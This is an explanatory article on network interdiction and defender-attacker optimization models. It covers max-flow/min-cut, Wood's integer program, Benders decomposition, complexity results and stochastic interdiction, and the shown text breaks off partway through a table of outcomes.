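# Stochastic network interdiction and defender-attacker models for protecting infrastructure

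## What is network interdiction?

Network interdiction is a family of problems in operations research and game theory. An interdictor with a limited budget destroys, blocks or inspects parts of a network, and an opponent then makes the best use of what is left. The network may be a railway, a power grid, a supply chain or the back roads of a border region. The interdictor must anticipate how the opponent will reroute around the damage, so simply ranking links by importance does not solve the problem.

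The opponent is usually an operator or an evader. An operator runs the network and wants to move as much traffic, power or cargo through it as possible. An evader only wants to cross the network along one path without meeting a patrol.

*Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems* (Cormican, 1995) gives a small example from the drug war. Traffickers ship cocaine from Colombia to Miami by two routes. The route through Nicaragua can carry 10 kg a month, and the route through Jamaica and Nassau can carry 20 kg. If the police can close one leg of either route, they should close a leg of the Jamaica route, and 10 kg a month still arrives. If closing the Nicaragua route costs $1 million, closing the Jamaica route costs $3 million, and the police have $2 million, they can afford to close only the Nicaragua route, and 20 kg a month still arrives.

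### Networks, flows and cuts

A directed network consists of nodes (towns, junctions, substations) and arcs, each leading one way from one node to another. Every arc has a capacity, the most it can carry in a given time. A flow assigns each arc an amount no greater than its capacity. The amount entering each node must equal the amount leaving it, except at the source, where the traffic starts, and the sink, where it ends. The maximum flow is the largest total that a flow can carry from source to sink.

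Restricting the model to one-way arcs loses very little generality. A two-way road can be modeled as a pair of opposite arcs that a single attack removes together. A junction that the interdictor can attack can be modeled as two nodes joined by an arc with the junction's capacity.

A cut is defined by dividing the nodes into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. It consists of the arcs leading from the source's group to the sink's group, and its capacity is the sum of their capacities. All traffic from the source to the sink must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the cut with the smallest capacity, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in the 1950s.

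Suppose three separate roads run from a source to a sink, each represented by a single arc. Their capacities are 10, 8 and 6 truckloads a day, so the maximum flow is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. The only cut contains all three roads and also has capacity 24. An interdictor who can destroy one road should destroy the one with capacity 10, which leaves a maximum flow of 14. With two attacks, the interdictor should destroy the roads with capacities 10 and 8, which leaves 6.

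The choice is obvious here because the roads do not interact, but in most real networks they do. Suppose a highway crosses a river on two parallel bridges, either of which could carry all of its traffic. Losing one bridge changes nothing, but losing both closes the highway. An interdictor who scores targets one at a time will rate each bridge as worthless and miss the pair.

### Linear programs, duals and whole numbers

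A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers that maximize or minimize a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums of the same numbers within fixed limits. Maximum flow is a linear program in which the numbers are the amounts on the arcs, and the limits are the capacities and the balance at each node. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly.

Every linear program has a dual, which assigns a weight to each limit in the original. If the original is a maximization, the dual minimizes the sum of the limits times their weights, while keeping that sum at least as large as any value the original can reach. When the original has a best solution, so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal. For maximum flow, there is always a best dual solution in which each arc's capacity has weight 0 or 1, and the arcs with weight 1 form a minimum cut. In the three-road example, every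 road has weight 1 and the sum is 24. A weight of 1 there means that widening the road by one truckload raises the maximum flow by one.

Duality is useful in interdiction because the interdictor minimizes the same quantity that the operator maximizes, which makes the problem awkward to solve directly. Replacing the operator's problem with its dual gives two minimizations, which a modeller can then merge into one.

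A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Interdiction usually needs this because a bridge either stands (0) or does not (1), and a strike cannot be split between two bridges. The requirement makes the problem harder to solve, because the fast methods for linear programs no longer suffice on their own and the number of possible plans can be very large. One of Cormican's test networks has 84 arcs open to attack, and there are more than 400 million ways to choose six of them.

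### What the interdictor wants

In most models, the interdictor tries to minimize the opponent's maximum flow, maximize the length of the opponent's shortest path, or minimize an evader's chance of getting through undetected. Richard Wollmer, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had written about versions of all three problems by 1968.

Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, based the choice of target on how many trains the enemy has. If the number is unlimited, track capacity limits the enemy, and the interdictor should hit the link whose loss most reduces the flow. If trains are scarce, there is track to spare, and the better target is the link whose loss forces the trains onto the longest routes. The two aims can easily call for different targets. If the road of capacity 6 is the quickest of the three roads above, an interdictor who wants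 to cut the flow destroys the road of capacity 10, while one who wants to cause delay destroys the road of capacity 6.

Neither aim is much use against guerrillas. Wollmer (1968), in *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks*, argued that infiltrators need so few supplies that bombing could never push a network's capacity below their requirements. The alternative is to post forces on arcs and nodes to minimize an infiltrator's chance of getting through, assuming he picks the path with the best odds. For each arc and node, the model requires an estimate of the probability that a force posted there would stop an infiltrator who comes past. In Wollmer's example, this probability is 0.504, the product of three guesses: a 0.8 chance that the force gets there first, a 0.9 chance that it spots the infiltrator, and a 0.7 chance that it wins the fight.

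### The order of play

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan, and a follower observes the plan and then responds. In network interdiction the interdictor normally leads, so it has to judge each plan by the opponent's best response. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a game, but the optimization problem is the same either way. Cormican describes the approach as "not game-theoretic", on the grounds that the interdictor strikes with impunity and the network's user can only reroute. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, treat sequences of moves like this as Stackelberg games.

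A pure strategy is a single plan, such as "destroy the road of capacity 10". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several plans, and the player uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The standard assumption, which Wollmer spelled out in 1968, is that the opponent learns the probabilities but not which plan was drawn.

Choosing targets at random doesn't help an interdictor whose opponent sees which roads are wrecked before choosing a route. It can help with a patrol, because the opponent has to choose without seeing where the patrol is. If a single checkpoint stays on one of the three roads, a smuggler who knows where it is will always take another road. If it moves at random and spends a third of the time on each road, the smuggler has a one in three chance of meeting it whichever road he takes.

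### Who is the defender?

An interdictor is whoever tries to disrupt the use of a network, whether an adversary or an authority. When terrorists attack a power grid, they are the interdictor, and the analyst is trying to help the grid's operator. When a coast guard stops smugglers, the coast guard is the interdictor and the smugglers are the network's users. The mathematics can be identical, but "defender" may refer to the network's operator in the first case and the interdictor in the second, which makes it harder to read across the literature.

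Alderson and colleagues use "defender" for the side that owns the infrastructure, pays for protection before the attack, and runs the damaged system afterwards. They allow the investor and the operator to be separate bodies, as long as both have the same goals. *Exact algorithms for solving a Euclidean maximum flow network interdiction problem* uses "defender" as another word for the operator who maximizes flow. It studies attacks that can land anywhere on a map and weaken arcs according to their distance from the blast.

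In drug enforcement, the roles are reversed and the protecting side interdicts. In Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), the interdictor represents US and allied forces trying to catch drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. Work on security games, where guards patrol at random, calls this side the defender. Both uses of "defender" appear in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), which defines the attacker as terrorists and the defender as "us". Its examples include the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which is to be protected from damage, and the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona, whose job is to intercept people. The terms interdictor, operator and evader avoid the confusion because they describe what a player does to the network, without specifying whose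 side the player is on.

### From the Soviet railways to mathematical programming

Accounts of network interdiction usually start with a secret RAND study for the US Air Force, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955). Harris and Ross wanted a quick way to estimate how much the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe could carry, and how air attack would affect that capacity. They used "interdiction" to mean the interruption of rail movement by any form of air power. They objected to specialists' tendency at the time to picture a rail network as a bundle of through lines, because trains might still get through by other routes even if an air force cut every one of those lines.

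Harris and Ross used railway operating divisions, which are administrative districts, as the nodes of their own model, and estimated how much traffic each division could pass to its neighbours in a day. The resulting network had 44 nodes and 105 links, according to Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*. They found a flow of 163,000 tons a day towards Poland, Czechoslovakia and Austria using a "flooding" technique, which pushes as much traffic forward as possible and then sends back whatever gets stuck. Flooding does not guarantee the largest flow, but they also identified a bottleneck, or cut in modern terms, with a capacity of exactly 163,000 tons a day, which proves that no larger flow exists. For supplies going to Germany, the bottleneck was instead at the Oder river, with a capacity of 152,000 tons a day.

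Ford and Fulkerson later credited Harris with posing the maximum flow problem to them. The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999 at the request of Schrijver, who argues that Harris and Ross were actually looking for the minimum cut. He seems right about their purpose, although they stated their computing task as finding the largest flow. They located the bottleneck and could test the effect of losing particular divisions, but they set no attack budget and had no method for choosing the best few links to attack.

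Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, asked which *n* arcs would reduce the maximum flow the most if removed. The stated application was roads closed by repairs or accidents rather than attacks. The method works on networks that can be drawn on paper without any arcs crossing, with the source and the sink on the outer edge. The arcs divide the drawing into regions, and a path through these regions from one side of the drawing to the other crosses a set of arcs that forms a cut. If the path's length is the total capacity of the arcs it crosses, the shortest path gives the minimum cut. Removing *n* arcs is equivalent to leaving *n* of the crossed arcs out of that total. Wollmer's algorithm finds the shortest path to each region with no arcs left out, then with one, and so on up to *n*. In the example of the three roads, the shortest path has length 24, and leaving out the road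 of capacity 10 reduces it to 14.

The first wave of studies came during the Vietnam War, when American planners were trying to destroy enemy supply lines. Durbin (1966), in *An Interdiction Model of Highway Transportation*, described a RAND computer program for road networks of up to 1,000 links. The program finds the link whose loss reduces the flow most, removes it, and repeats until it has used up the day's quota of attacks or traffic has stopped. It then moves to the next day and restores any links whose repair time has passed. Because it picks links one at a time, it can miss combinations like the two parallel bridges. Mustin (1967), in *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network*, studied how to divide a limited number of sorties among targets, and McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, gave an algorithm for a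 budgeted version of the problem. Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, used branch and bound, a search that discards groups of plans once it can show that none beats the best plan found so far.

Interest revived around 1990, this time because of the drug war. Cormican complains that nearly all the earlier work was tied to a particular application and hard to adapt. Wollmer's 1964 method, for instance, requires a suitable drawing of the network and assumes that every arc costs the same to remove. Steinrauf in 1991 and Kevin Wood of the Naval Postgraduate School in 1993 wrote the problem as an integer program, which works for a network of any shape. Wood's version also extends to several sources and sinks, several kinds of resource, and partial damage to an arc, without a new algorithm for each case.

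## How is the problem solved when everything is known?

Suppose every attack is certain to work and the interdictor knows every capacity. The integer program in Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) turns the two players' problems into a single minimization that an ordinary solver can handle.

### Turning two problems into one

Write u(e) for the capacity of arc e, r(e) for the cost of attacking it, and R for the interdictor's budget. The interdictor chooses y(e), which is 1 for an attack on arc e and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses x(e), the flow on arc e, and F is the total flow that reaches the sink. The interdictor wants to

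> minimize over y the maximum over x of F
>
> subject to 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e) · (1 − y(e)) for every arc e
>
> and Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R,

with flow in equal to flow out at every node between the source and the sink. The factor 1 − y(e) sets an attacked arc's capacity to zero.

Brown and colleagues describe Wood's method as three moves: fix the attack, take the dual of the operator's problem, then release the attack.

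With the attack fixed, every y(e) is just a number, and the operator faces an ordinary maximum flow problem on the damaged network. Its dual is the minimum cut problem. Give each node i a label α(i), which is 0 in the source's group and 1 in the sink's group, and give each arc e a weight β(e) of at least 0. The dual is to

> minimize Σ u(e) · (1 − y(e)) · β(e)
>
> subject to β(e) ≥ α(j) − α(i) for every arc e from node i to node j.

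The difference α(j) − α(i) equals 1 only for arcs that lead from the source's group to the sink's group. Those arcs form the cut, so they need weight 1 and all others can have weight 0. The sum is then the cut's remaining capacity after the attack.

Releasing the attack makes y(e) a choice again. Both players' problems are now minimizations, so they merge into one. The catch is that the sum now multiplies y(e) by β(e), and a linear program can't contain products of unknowns. Wood's program avoids the product by letting β(e) count only the cut arcs that survive:

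> minimize Σ u(e) · β(e)
>
> subject to β(e) + y(e) ≥ α(j) − α(i) for every arc e from node i to node j
>
> and Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R, with every variable 0 or 1.

For every arc in the cut, either y(e) or β(e) must be 1. Setting y(e) to 1 uses some of the budget, and setting β(e) to 1 adds the arc's capacity to the total. So the interdictor is choosing a cut and removing as much of its capacity as the budget allows. The cut's remaining capacity is the operator's flow.

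In the example with three roads of capacities 10, 8 and 6, each attack costs 1 and the budget is 1. The only cut contains all three roads, so each road needs y = 1 or β = 1, and the budget allows y = 1 for only one of them. The remaining capacity is 8 + 6 = 14 if the attack destroys the road of capacity 10, 10 + 6 = 16 if it destroys the road of capacity 8, and 10 + 8 = 18 if it destroys the road of capacity 6. The best plan is therefore to destroy the road of capacity 10.

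In a larger network, the best cut to attack is often not the minimum cut of the undamaged network. Suppose three roads of capacity 8 each lead from the source to a town, and two roads of capacity 20 and 6 lead from the town to the sink. The first group is the minimum cut, with a capacity of 24 against 26 for the second. But destroying one road in the first group leaves a capacity of 16, while destroying the road of capacity 20 leaves only 6.

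An interdictor never needs to spread an attack over several cuts. After any attack, the remaining capacity of some cut equals the operator's maximum flow. Restoring the destroyed arcs outside that cut would not raise its capacity, so the flow could not rise, and destroying those arcs was unnecessary. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, credit this observation to Cynthia Phillips, who studied interdiction in the early 1990s.

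Solvers usually apply branch and bound to such a program. They first drop the whole-number requirement, which gives a linear program called the relaxation. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the flow that remains after any real attack. If this bound is close to the true minimum, the solver can discard large groups of attack plans at once.

In Wood's program the relaxed answer can be very far off. Suppose the only road has capacity 100 and costs 10 to destroy, and the budget is 9. No attack is affordable, so the flow stays at 100. The relaxation allows nine tenths of the road to be destroyed, which cuts the flow to 10. A solver could easily rule out this case, since the road costs more than the whole budget. But Altner and colleagues proved in 2010 that no constant limits the ratio between the true answer and the relaxed one, even after they added two families of constraints to tighten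 the program, according to a review in Bentoumi, Furini and colleagues (2025), *Integer linear programming formulations for the maximum flow blocker problem*.

### Charging for the use of a destroyed arc

Another way to avoid the product is to leave an attacked arc at full capacity but impose a penalty p on the operator for every unit of flow sent along it. If p is at least the most a unit of capacity could ever be worth to the operator, the operator gains nothing by using the arc, so the penalty has the same effect as destroying the arc.

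For maximum flow, a penalty of 1 is enough. Each unit that reaches the sink adds 1 to the operator's objective, and crossing an attacked arc subtracts 1, so the operator gains nothing by sending flow through attacked arcs. The operator maximizes F − Σ y(e) · x(e), with the original capacities. The attack now appears in the operator's objective instead of the limits on flow, so taking the dual moves it into the constraints, where it is multiplied only by the constant p. With p = 1, the result is exactly Wood's program.

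The penalty device matters more when the operator minimizes costs, because then the right penalty is not obvious. A huge penalty is valid but makes the relaxation useless. With a penalty of p, the constraint on each arc of the cut becomes β(e) + p · y(e) ≥ 1. In the three-road example with p = 3, the relaxation can assign a third of an attack to each road, which satisfies every constraint with β = 0 and gives a flow of zero. With p = 1, it gives the correct flow of 14.

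Brown and colleagues show how to find a smaller penalty for a crude-oil pipeline. When the operator can't deliver a barrel, it pays a fixed cost, such as the price of replacing the oil on the spot market. The capacity to move one barrel can't be worth more than that cost, so the cost is a valid penalty. But shipping the barrel also costs money, so the modeller can subtract the smallest shipping cost that any delivery might incur, then add a small safety margin.

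### Benders decomposition as attack and rerouting

A solver can be applied directly to Wood's program, but it may fail on large networks. Benders decomposition splits the program into two smaller problems, a master problem and a subproblem. Solving the master problem gives an attack, based on a short list of flows that the operator might send. Solving the subproblem gives the operator's best flow after that attack, which is then added to the list.

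Suppose the operator is sending flow x, with total F. If the interdictor attacks the arcs with y(e) = 1, the operator loses at most the flow on those arcs, even if it doesn't reroute anything. At least F − Σ x(e) · y(e) must therefore get through. Each flow on the list gives one such constraint, and the master problem is to

> minimize z
>
> subject to z ≥ F − Σ x(e) · y(e) for every flow x on the list
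>
> and Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R.

The master problem's list leaves out most of the operator's options, so its answer is a lower bound on the best result the attacker can achieve. The subproblem gives the flow that the operator can send after the proposed attack, which is an upper bound. The method stops when the two bounds are close enough.

Suppose the highway with the two parallel bridges, A and B, carries 10 truckloads a day, and a separate tunnel carries 8. The interdictor can destroy one bridge or the tunnel, but not the highway.

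1. The operator starts by sending 10 over bridge A and 8 through the tunnel. Judging by this flow alone, the interdictor should destroy bridge A, which would leave 8.
2. The operator moves the highway traffic to bridge B, and 18 truckloads still arrive. This second flow joins the list.
3. An attack on either bridge now leaves 18 in one of the two flows, while an attack on the tunnel leaves 10 in both. The interdictor destroys the tunnel, and 10 truckloads arrive, as predicted. The bounds meet.

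The first round was wasted because the operator happened to put all its highway traffic on one bridge, which made that bridge look vital. Cormican devised a "flow-dispersion heuristic" to prevent this. Among all the maximum flows, it looks for the one with the smallest sum of squared arc flows, which keeps the flow on each arc small. In the example, that puts 5 on each bridge and 8 in the tunnel. The tunnel is now clearly the best target, and the method finishes in one round.

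Minimizing the squares exactly is slow, so Cormican tried three approximations. The most successful on larger problems replaces each arc with several parallel arcs of increasing cost, so that the operator fills the lower-cost arcs throughout the network before using any higher-cost ones.

Cormican's tests used artificial grid networks with random capacities, in which about half the arcs were open to attack and each attack cost one unit. This is how the method performed on a grid of 900 nodes and 1,740 arcs, using a 60 MHz Pentium PC:

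| Budget | Cormican: Benders alone | Cormican: Benders with flow dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 rounds, 24 seconds | 2 rounds, 42 seconds |
| 6 | 16 rounds, 39 seconds | 3 rounds, 1 minute |
| 9 | stopped after more than 40 rounds and 6 hours | 7 rounds, 2 minutes 27 seconds |
| 12 | not tried | 15 rounds, 27 minutes 32 seconds |

In these runs, the heuristic always cut the number of rounds, but it saved time only once the problem was hard. On a smaller grid of 100 nodes with a budget of 6, it doubled the rounds from 8 to 16 and raised the time from 5 seconds to 39. The jump in difficulty at a budget of 9 came from the master problem. The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the budget, and the master problem gains another constraint every round, while the flow problems stay easy.

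The largest test had 3,200 nodes, 6,280 arcs and a budget of 12, and ran on a faster IBM workstation. Benders decomposition with flow dispersion took 37 minutes of solver time. A direct branch-and-bound run on Wood's program hit its time limit after 1 hour 58 minutes without a satisfactory answer. Cormican bases the abstract's claim that decomposition needs less than a third of the time on this comparison. Cormican also claims there that the flow-dispersion heuristic cuts decomposition time to a fifth or less, which is true of the 900-node grid with a budget of 9. The two gains can't be multiplied, because the 37-minute run already used the heuristic.

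The comparison also leaves out the time the modelling software spent passing data. With that time included, the decomposition run took 5 hours 44 minutes, compared with 3 hours 9 minutes for the direct run when it stopped. Cormican reasonably attributes this to the prototype software. One large network on 1995 solvers is weak evidence for ranking the two approaches in general, and a modern solver might well do better on Wood's program directly. The decomposition method itself is the more durable result, and it also extends to uncertain networks, where it is called the L-shaped method.

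### Making the shortest path longer

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-path network interdiction*, study an interdictor who wants to cause delay and can either destroy an arc or lengthen it. Let c(e) be the normal travel time on arc e, d(e) the delay that an attack adds, and y(e) equal 1 if the arc is attacked and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the path from source to sink with the smallest total of c(e) + d(e) · y(e) over its arcs.

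This is a cost attack from the start, so the dual causes no trouble. Give each node i a time π(i), with zero at the source. The merged problem is to

> maximize π(sink)
>
> subject to π(j) ≤ π(i) + c(e) + d(e) · y(e) for every arc e from node i to node j
>
> and Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R.

The constraints stop the time at any node from exceeding the length of the quickest route to it. Maximizing the time at the sink raises it to that length, and the interdictor picks the attack that raises it most. If three separate roads take 3, 4 and 6 hours, and an attack adds 5 hours, a single attack should hit the 3-hour road, so the operator needs 4 hours. A second attack should hit the 4-hour road, which raises the time to 6 hours.

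A solver can handle this program directly, but Israeli and Wood developed two faster decomposition methods. In both, the subproblem finds the shortest path after a proposed attack. The basic Benders constraint is that the operator's travel time can't exceed the length of any path already found, including any delays the new attack adds to it.

Israeli and Wood's first method adds stronger constraints to the master problem, which they call "supervalid inequalities". Suppose the best attack so far forces a journey of 5 hours, and a new proposal leaves a path of 4 hours. Any attack that beats 5 hours must hit at least one arc on that path that the new proposal did not, so the method can add a constraint requiring this. Unlike an ordinary valid constraint, which keeps every feasible attack, this one can exclude feasible attacks, and even optimal ones if they only tie with the best attack so far,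 but it never excludes a better one.

The second method uses only these constraints in its master problem. The interdictor looks for a set of arcs that is within the budget and satisfies every constraint found so far, which is a set-covering problem. When no such set exists, the best attack found so far is optimal. Israeli and Wood report that their decomposition methods were faster than direct solution by "orders of magnitude", and that the supervalid inequalities also sped up the direct approach.

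### When the target is fixed and the budget is not

In what Bentoumi and colleagues call the maximum flow blocker problem, the planner knows how much flow is tolerable and must find the cheapest set of arcs whose removal brings the maximum flow down to that threshold. In the three-road example, if all roads cost the same to attack, a threshold of 14 requires one attack and a threshold of 10 requires two.

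The same calculation measures resilience. Suppose all arcs in a telecommunications network take the same resources to remove. If the smallest blocking set has two arcs, the network can lose any one arc and still carry more than the threshold. Bentoumi and colleagues give an example with nine nodes and a maximum flow of 36. It takes two failures to reduce the flow to 10 or less, and the worst pair reduces it to 7.

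They also give the first integer programs designed for the blocker problem and show how to convert solutions between the blocker and interdiction problems. A planner who wants the whole trade-off between cost and flow can solve either problem repeatedly. Royset and Wood did this for interdiction in 2007 with a method that relaxes the budget constraint and searches for the plans that no other plan beats on both cost and flow.

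### How hard is it?

All the exact methods above can take impractically long on some networks. Computational complexity theory gives reason to think that no method can avoid this entirely.

Wood proved that deciding whether an attack within the attacker's budget can bring the maximum flow down to a given level is NP-complete, even when every arc takes one unit of resource to attack. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Here the proof is an attack, and checking it takes only one maximum flow calculation. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as everything else in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-complete problem whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

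The difficulty has little to do with large numbers. Chestnut and Zenklusen turn a puzzle about friendships into an interdiction problem. Their network has a node for each person in a group and a node for each friendship between them. The source sends one unit of flow to each person along an arc that the interdictor can't attack. Links run from each person to each of their friendships, and from each friendship to the sink. These links have unlimited capacity, and cutting each one uses one unit of the interdictor's budget.

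To stop the flow from a set of people, the interdictor has to cut one link for every friendship that involves any of them. If both friends are in the set, it cuts the link from the friendship to the sink. If only one is, it cuts the link from that person to the friendship. The remaining flow equals the number of people outside the set, and only the friendships entirely among those people need no cut. If the interdictor can cut 10 fewer links than there are friendships, it therefore minimizes the flow by leaving the smallest set of people with at least 10 friendships among them. Five people have 10 friendships only if they are all friends with each other, so the interdictor can reduce the flow to 5 exactly when the group contains five mutual friends. Finding a set of mutual friends of a given size is the NP-complete problem known as Clique.

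The problem is easier on planar networks (those without crossing arcs), where Wollmer's 1964 method, which was designed for them, is fast. Once attack costs differ, the problem is NP-complete on planar networks too. Even choosing which of a set of parallel roads between two towns to destroy is then the knapsack problem of getting the most value out of a limited budget. But this is a milder kind of hardness, and Phillips found algorithms for planar networks that are fast when the numbers involved are modest, and others that get as close to the best answer as the user likes in reasonable time.

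A fixed number of attacks also makes the problem easy in theory, because the interdictor can try every combination. Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, points out that this approach fails for an interdictor who acts at random. In practice, the number of combinations also soon becomes too large to check.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

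If the best attack is too hard to compute, a planner might accept one that is provably close to it. For general networks, the known guarantees of closeness are weak.

Burch and colleagues published an algorithm in 2003 that returns one of two kinds of attack, but the user can't choose which. When its parameter is set to 1, the attack either stays within the budget and leaves at most twice as much flow as the best attack within the budget, or leaves no more flow than that best attack but may use up to twice the budget. Changing the parameter tightens one limit and loosens the other.

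Chestnut and Zenklusen gave the first algorithm that always stays within the budget and has an approximation guarantee. On an undirected network with n nodes, the flow remaining after its attack is at most 2(n − 1) times the minimum possible. In the simplest case, where all attacks cost the same, the best attack removes the largest arcs from some cut, so the arcs left in that cut are all at or below some threshold. The algorithm tries every threshold and looks for the cheapest way to separate the source from the sink using only the arcs above that threshold.

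Many small arcs may also cross the cut the algorithm finds. To limit this, the algorithm first merges any two nodes that the small arcs connect too strongly, so that no cut can separate them. The small arcs that cross the final cut can then carry at most n − 1 times the minimum flow. When costs differ, the knapsack problem adds the further factor of 2, which extra computing time can bring as close to 1 as desired.

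For a network of 900 nodes, the guarantee allows an attack that leaves up to 1,798 times as much flow as the best attack would. That is too loose to be useful to a planner, although the attack itself may be far better than the guarantee.

There is also evidence that a very good guarantee is impossible. The friendship network links interdiction to the densest *k*-subgraph problem, which asks for the *k* people with the most friendships among them. Chestnut and Zenklusen proved that an interdiction algorithm with a guarantee of α would yield an algorithm for densest *k*-subgraph with a guarantee of about 2α², where α is the guarantee on a network with up to the square of the original number of nodes. A constant factor for interdiction would therefore give a constant factor for densest *k*-subgraph, which researchers have sought for decades without success. Matuschke still cited this barrier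 in November 2025. No improvement on the factor of 2(n − 1) seems to have appeared, so a wide gap remains between the guarantees that algorithms achieve and those that have been ruled out.

All these guarantees concern the flow that remains. No fast algorithm can give any guarantee for the amount of flow an attack can remove unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Chestnut and Zenklusen show that it is NP-hard even to tell whether an attack within the budget can reduce the flow at all.

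Interdiction is nearly the same as finding a cut that takes few resources to attack and has little remaining capacity. Boeckmann, Helfrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable but Hard to Approximate*, prove that no fast scheme can approximate the trade-off between two such measures as closely as desired unless P = NP. This holds even when every arc counts one unit towards one measure and nothing towards the other. But *An FPTAS for Connectivity Interdiction* (2025) gives such a scheme for an interdictor who is free to split the network anywhere. Having to separate a particular source from a particular sink makes the problem much harder to approximate.

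## What changes when attacks may fail?

Wood's program assumes every attack succeeds. Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998) dropped that assumption in *Stochastic Network Interdiction*. In their model, the interdictor first chooses which arcs to attack, each attack then succeeds or fails at random, and the operator sees what is left and sends as much flow as possible. Much of this work first appeared in Cormican's 1995 thesis, which Wood and Morton supervised.

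### Expected flow

An attack on arc e succeeds with a known probability q(e) and reduces the arc's capacity to zero. Otherwise the arc keeps its full capacity. A scenario s specifies, for every arc open to attack, whether an attack there would succeed. Write I(e, s) = 1 if it would and 0 if not, and write p(s) for the probability of the scenario. The interdictor wants to

> minimize over y the sum Σ p(s) · F(y, s)
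>
> subject to Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R,

where F(y, s) is the maximum flow when each arc has capacity u(e) · (1 − I(e, s) · y(e)). The sum is the expected flow, or the average over many repetitions of the same plan. This is the stochastic network interdiction problem, or SNIP.

Suppose the only route from source to sink consists of two arcs in series, each with capacity 10, and an attack on either succeeds with probability one half. If attacks always worked, a single attack would stop all traffic and a second would add nothing. When each attack may fail, attacking one arc leaves an expected flow of 5. Attacking both reduces it to 2.5, because traffic gets through only if both attacks fail, which has probability one quarter. So the rule that an interdictor never needs to spread an attack over several cuts no longer holds.

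The possibility of failure can change the best plan. Suppose the network also has a side road of capacity 4 that runs directly from source to sink, and the interdictor has two attacks. If attacks always worked, the interdictor would stop all flow by hitting the side road and one arc of the main route. If each attack succeeds with probability one half, that plan leaves an expected flow of 5 + 2 = 7. The interdictor does better by hitting both arcs of the main route, which leaves 2.5 + 4 = 6.5.

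The problem is difficult because there are so many scenarios. With 84 arcs open to attack, there are 2^84, or about 2 × 10^25. For any single plan, only the attacked arcs matter. Sanchez and Wood (2001), in *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, a talk with the same title as the 1998 article, point out that R attempted attacks have only 2^R possible outcomes, so a plan with six attacks needs 64 maximum flow calculations. But this number doubles with each extra attack, and they note that computing the expected flow of a fixed plan is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Counting them all is at least as hard as finding one.

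A modeller could write every scenario into one large integer program, but Cormican and colleagues dismissed this as "computationally impractical for all but the smallest problems". Janjarassuk and Linderoth set out to test that judgment in *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (2006), using a random sample of the scenarios.

### Uncertain capacities and repeated attempts

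The version above, with uncertain attack success and known capacities, is SNIP(IB) in the 1998 article. In SNIP(CB) and SNIP(CD), the capacities are uncertain, and in SNIP(ICB), both attack success and capacities are uncertain. An arc that may have zero capacity can represent a road that may not exist, so the versions with uncertain capacities also cover uncertainty about the network's layout.

Cormican gives an example in which three agencies estimate how much cocaine traffickers can fly from Jamaica to Nassau each month. The first agency estimates 10 kg, the second estimates 20 kg, and the third thinks nobody uses the route. The planner assigns these estimates probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, according to how much confidence each agency deserves, so the average capacity is 11.5 kg.

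Using that average can lead the police to the wrong target. Suppose the other legs of the Jamaica route can carry 12 kg, the rival route through Nicaragua can carry 10 kg, and the police can close one route. Based on average capacities, the Jamaica route appears to carry 11.5 kg, so the police would close it. But when the flight can carry 20 kg, the other legs still limit the route to 12 kg. Its expected flow is therefore 0.35 × 10 + 0.40 × 12 = 8.3 kg, so the police should close the Nicaragua route.

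The L-shaped method, the version of Benders decomposition for uncertain networks, works well with a handful of scenarios like these. Each round solves a maximum flow problem for every scenario, then adds a constraint to the master problem using the probability-weighted average of those flows. Cormican tested this on the 900-node grid with five capacity scenarios and a budget of 3. It took 13 rounds and just under 3 minutes of solver time, compared with 8 rounds and 24 seconds when the capacities were known. Solving the five-scenario integer program directly had produced no satisfactory answer after 47 minutes.

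SNIP(IM) allows several attempts on the same arc, which Janjarassuk and Linderoth suggest may be useful when the chance of success is low. In the example of three parallel roads with capacities 10, 8 and 6, an interdictor with two attacks can attack the two largest roads once each or the largest road twice. If each attack succeeds with probability 0.5, attacking separate roads reduces the expected flow by 5 + 4 = 9. Attacking the largest road twice destroys it with probability 0.75 and reduces the expected flow by only 7.5. If the success probability is 0.1, separate attacks reduce the expected flow by 1.8, while two attacks on the largest road reduce it by 1.9, because the first attack is now unlikely to succeed and make the second redundant. Allowing repeated attempts requires a program with many more whole-number variables.

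### Two averages, both wrong

One way to simplify the problem is to replace every uncertain quantity with its average and solve a single ordinary interdiction problem. The result depends on whether the model represents a destroyed arc by setting its capacity to zero or by applying a penalty of 1 to each unit of flow on it. These representations are equivalent in any single scenario, but not after averaging.

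Here are the four possible outcomes when the interdictor attacks both arcs in series. Each has probability one quarter.

| Outcome | Capacities left | Maximum flow | Penalty for a unit that uses both arcs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
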